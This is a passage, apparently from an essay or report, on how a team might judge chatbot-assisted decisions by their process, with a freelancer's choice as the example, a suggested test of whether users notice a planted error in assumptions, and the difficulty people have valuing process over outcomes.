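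For the rest of the decision, the team can set goals for the process. It might require the chatbot to ask the freelancer what she wants from the change before giving an opinion, and to show at least one alternative, such as waiting a year. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) similarly suggests checking the assumptions and the quality of the evidence when results take a long time to arrive. The team could test whether users notice an error planted in the assumptions, such as an income figure from the wrong year. Benk and Sokol acknowledge that judging decisions by their process is difficult, because people tend to judge them by how they turned out. A freelancer who followed every step and still ended up worse off may not value the process.
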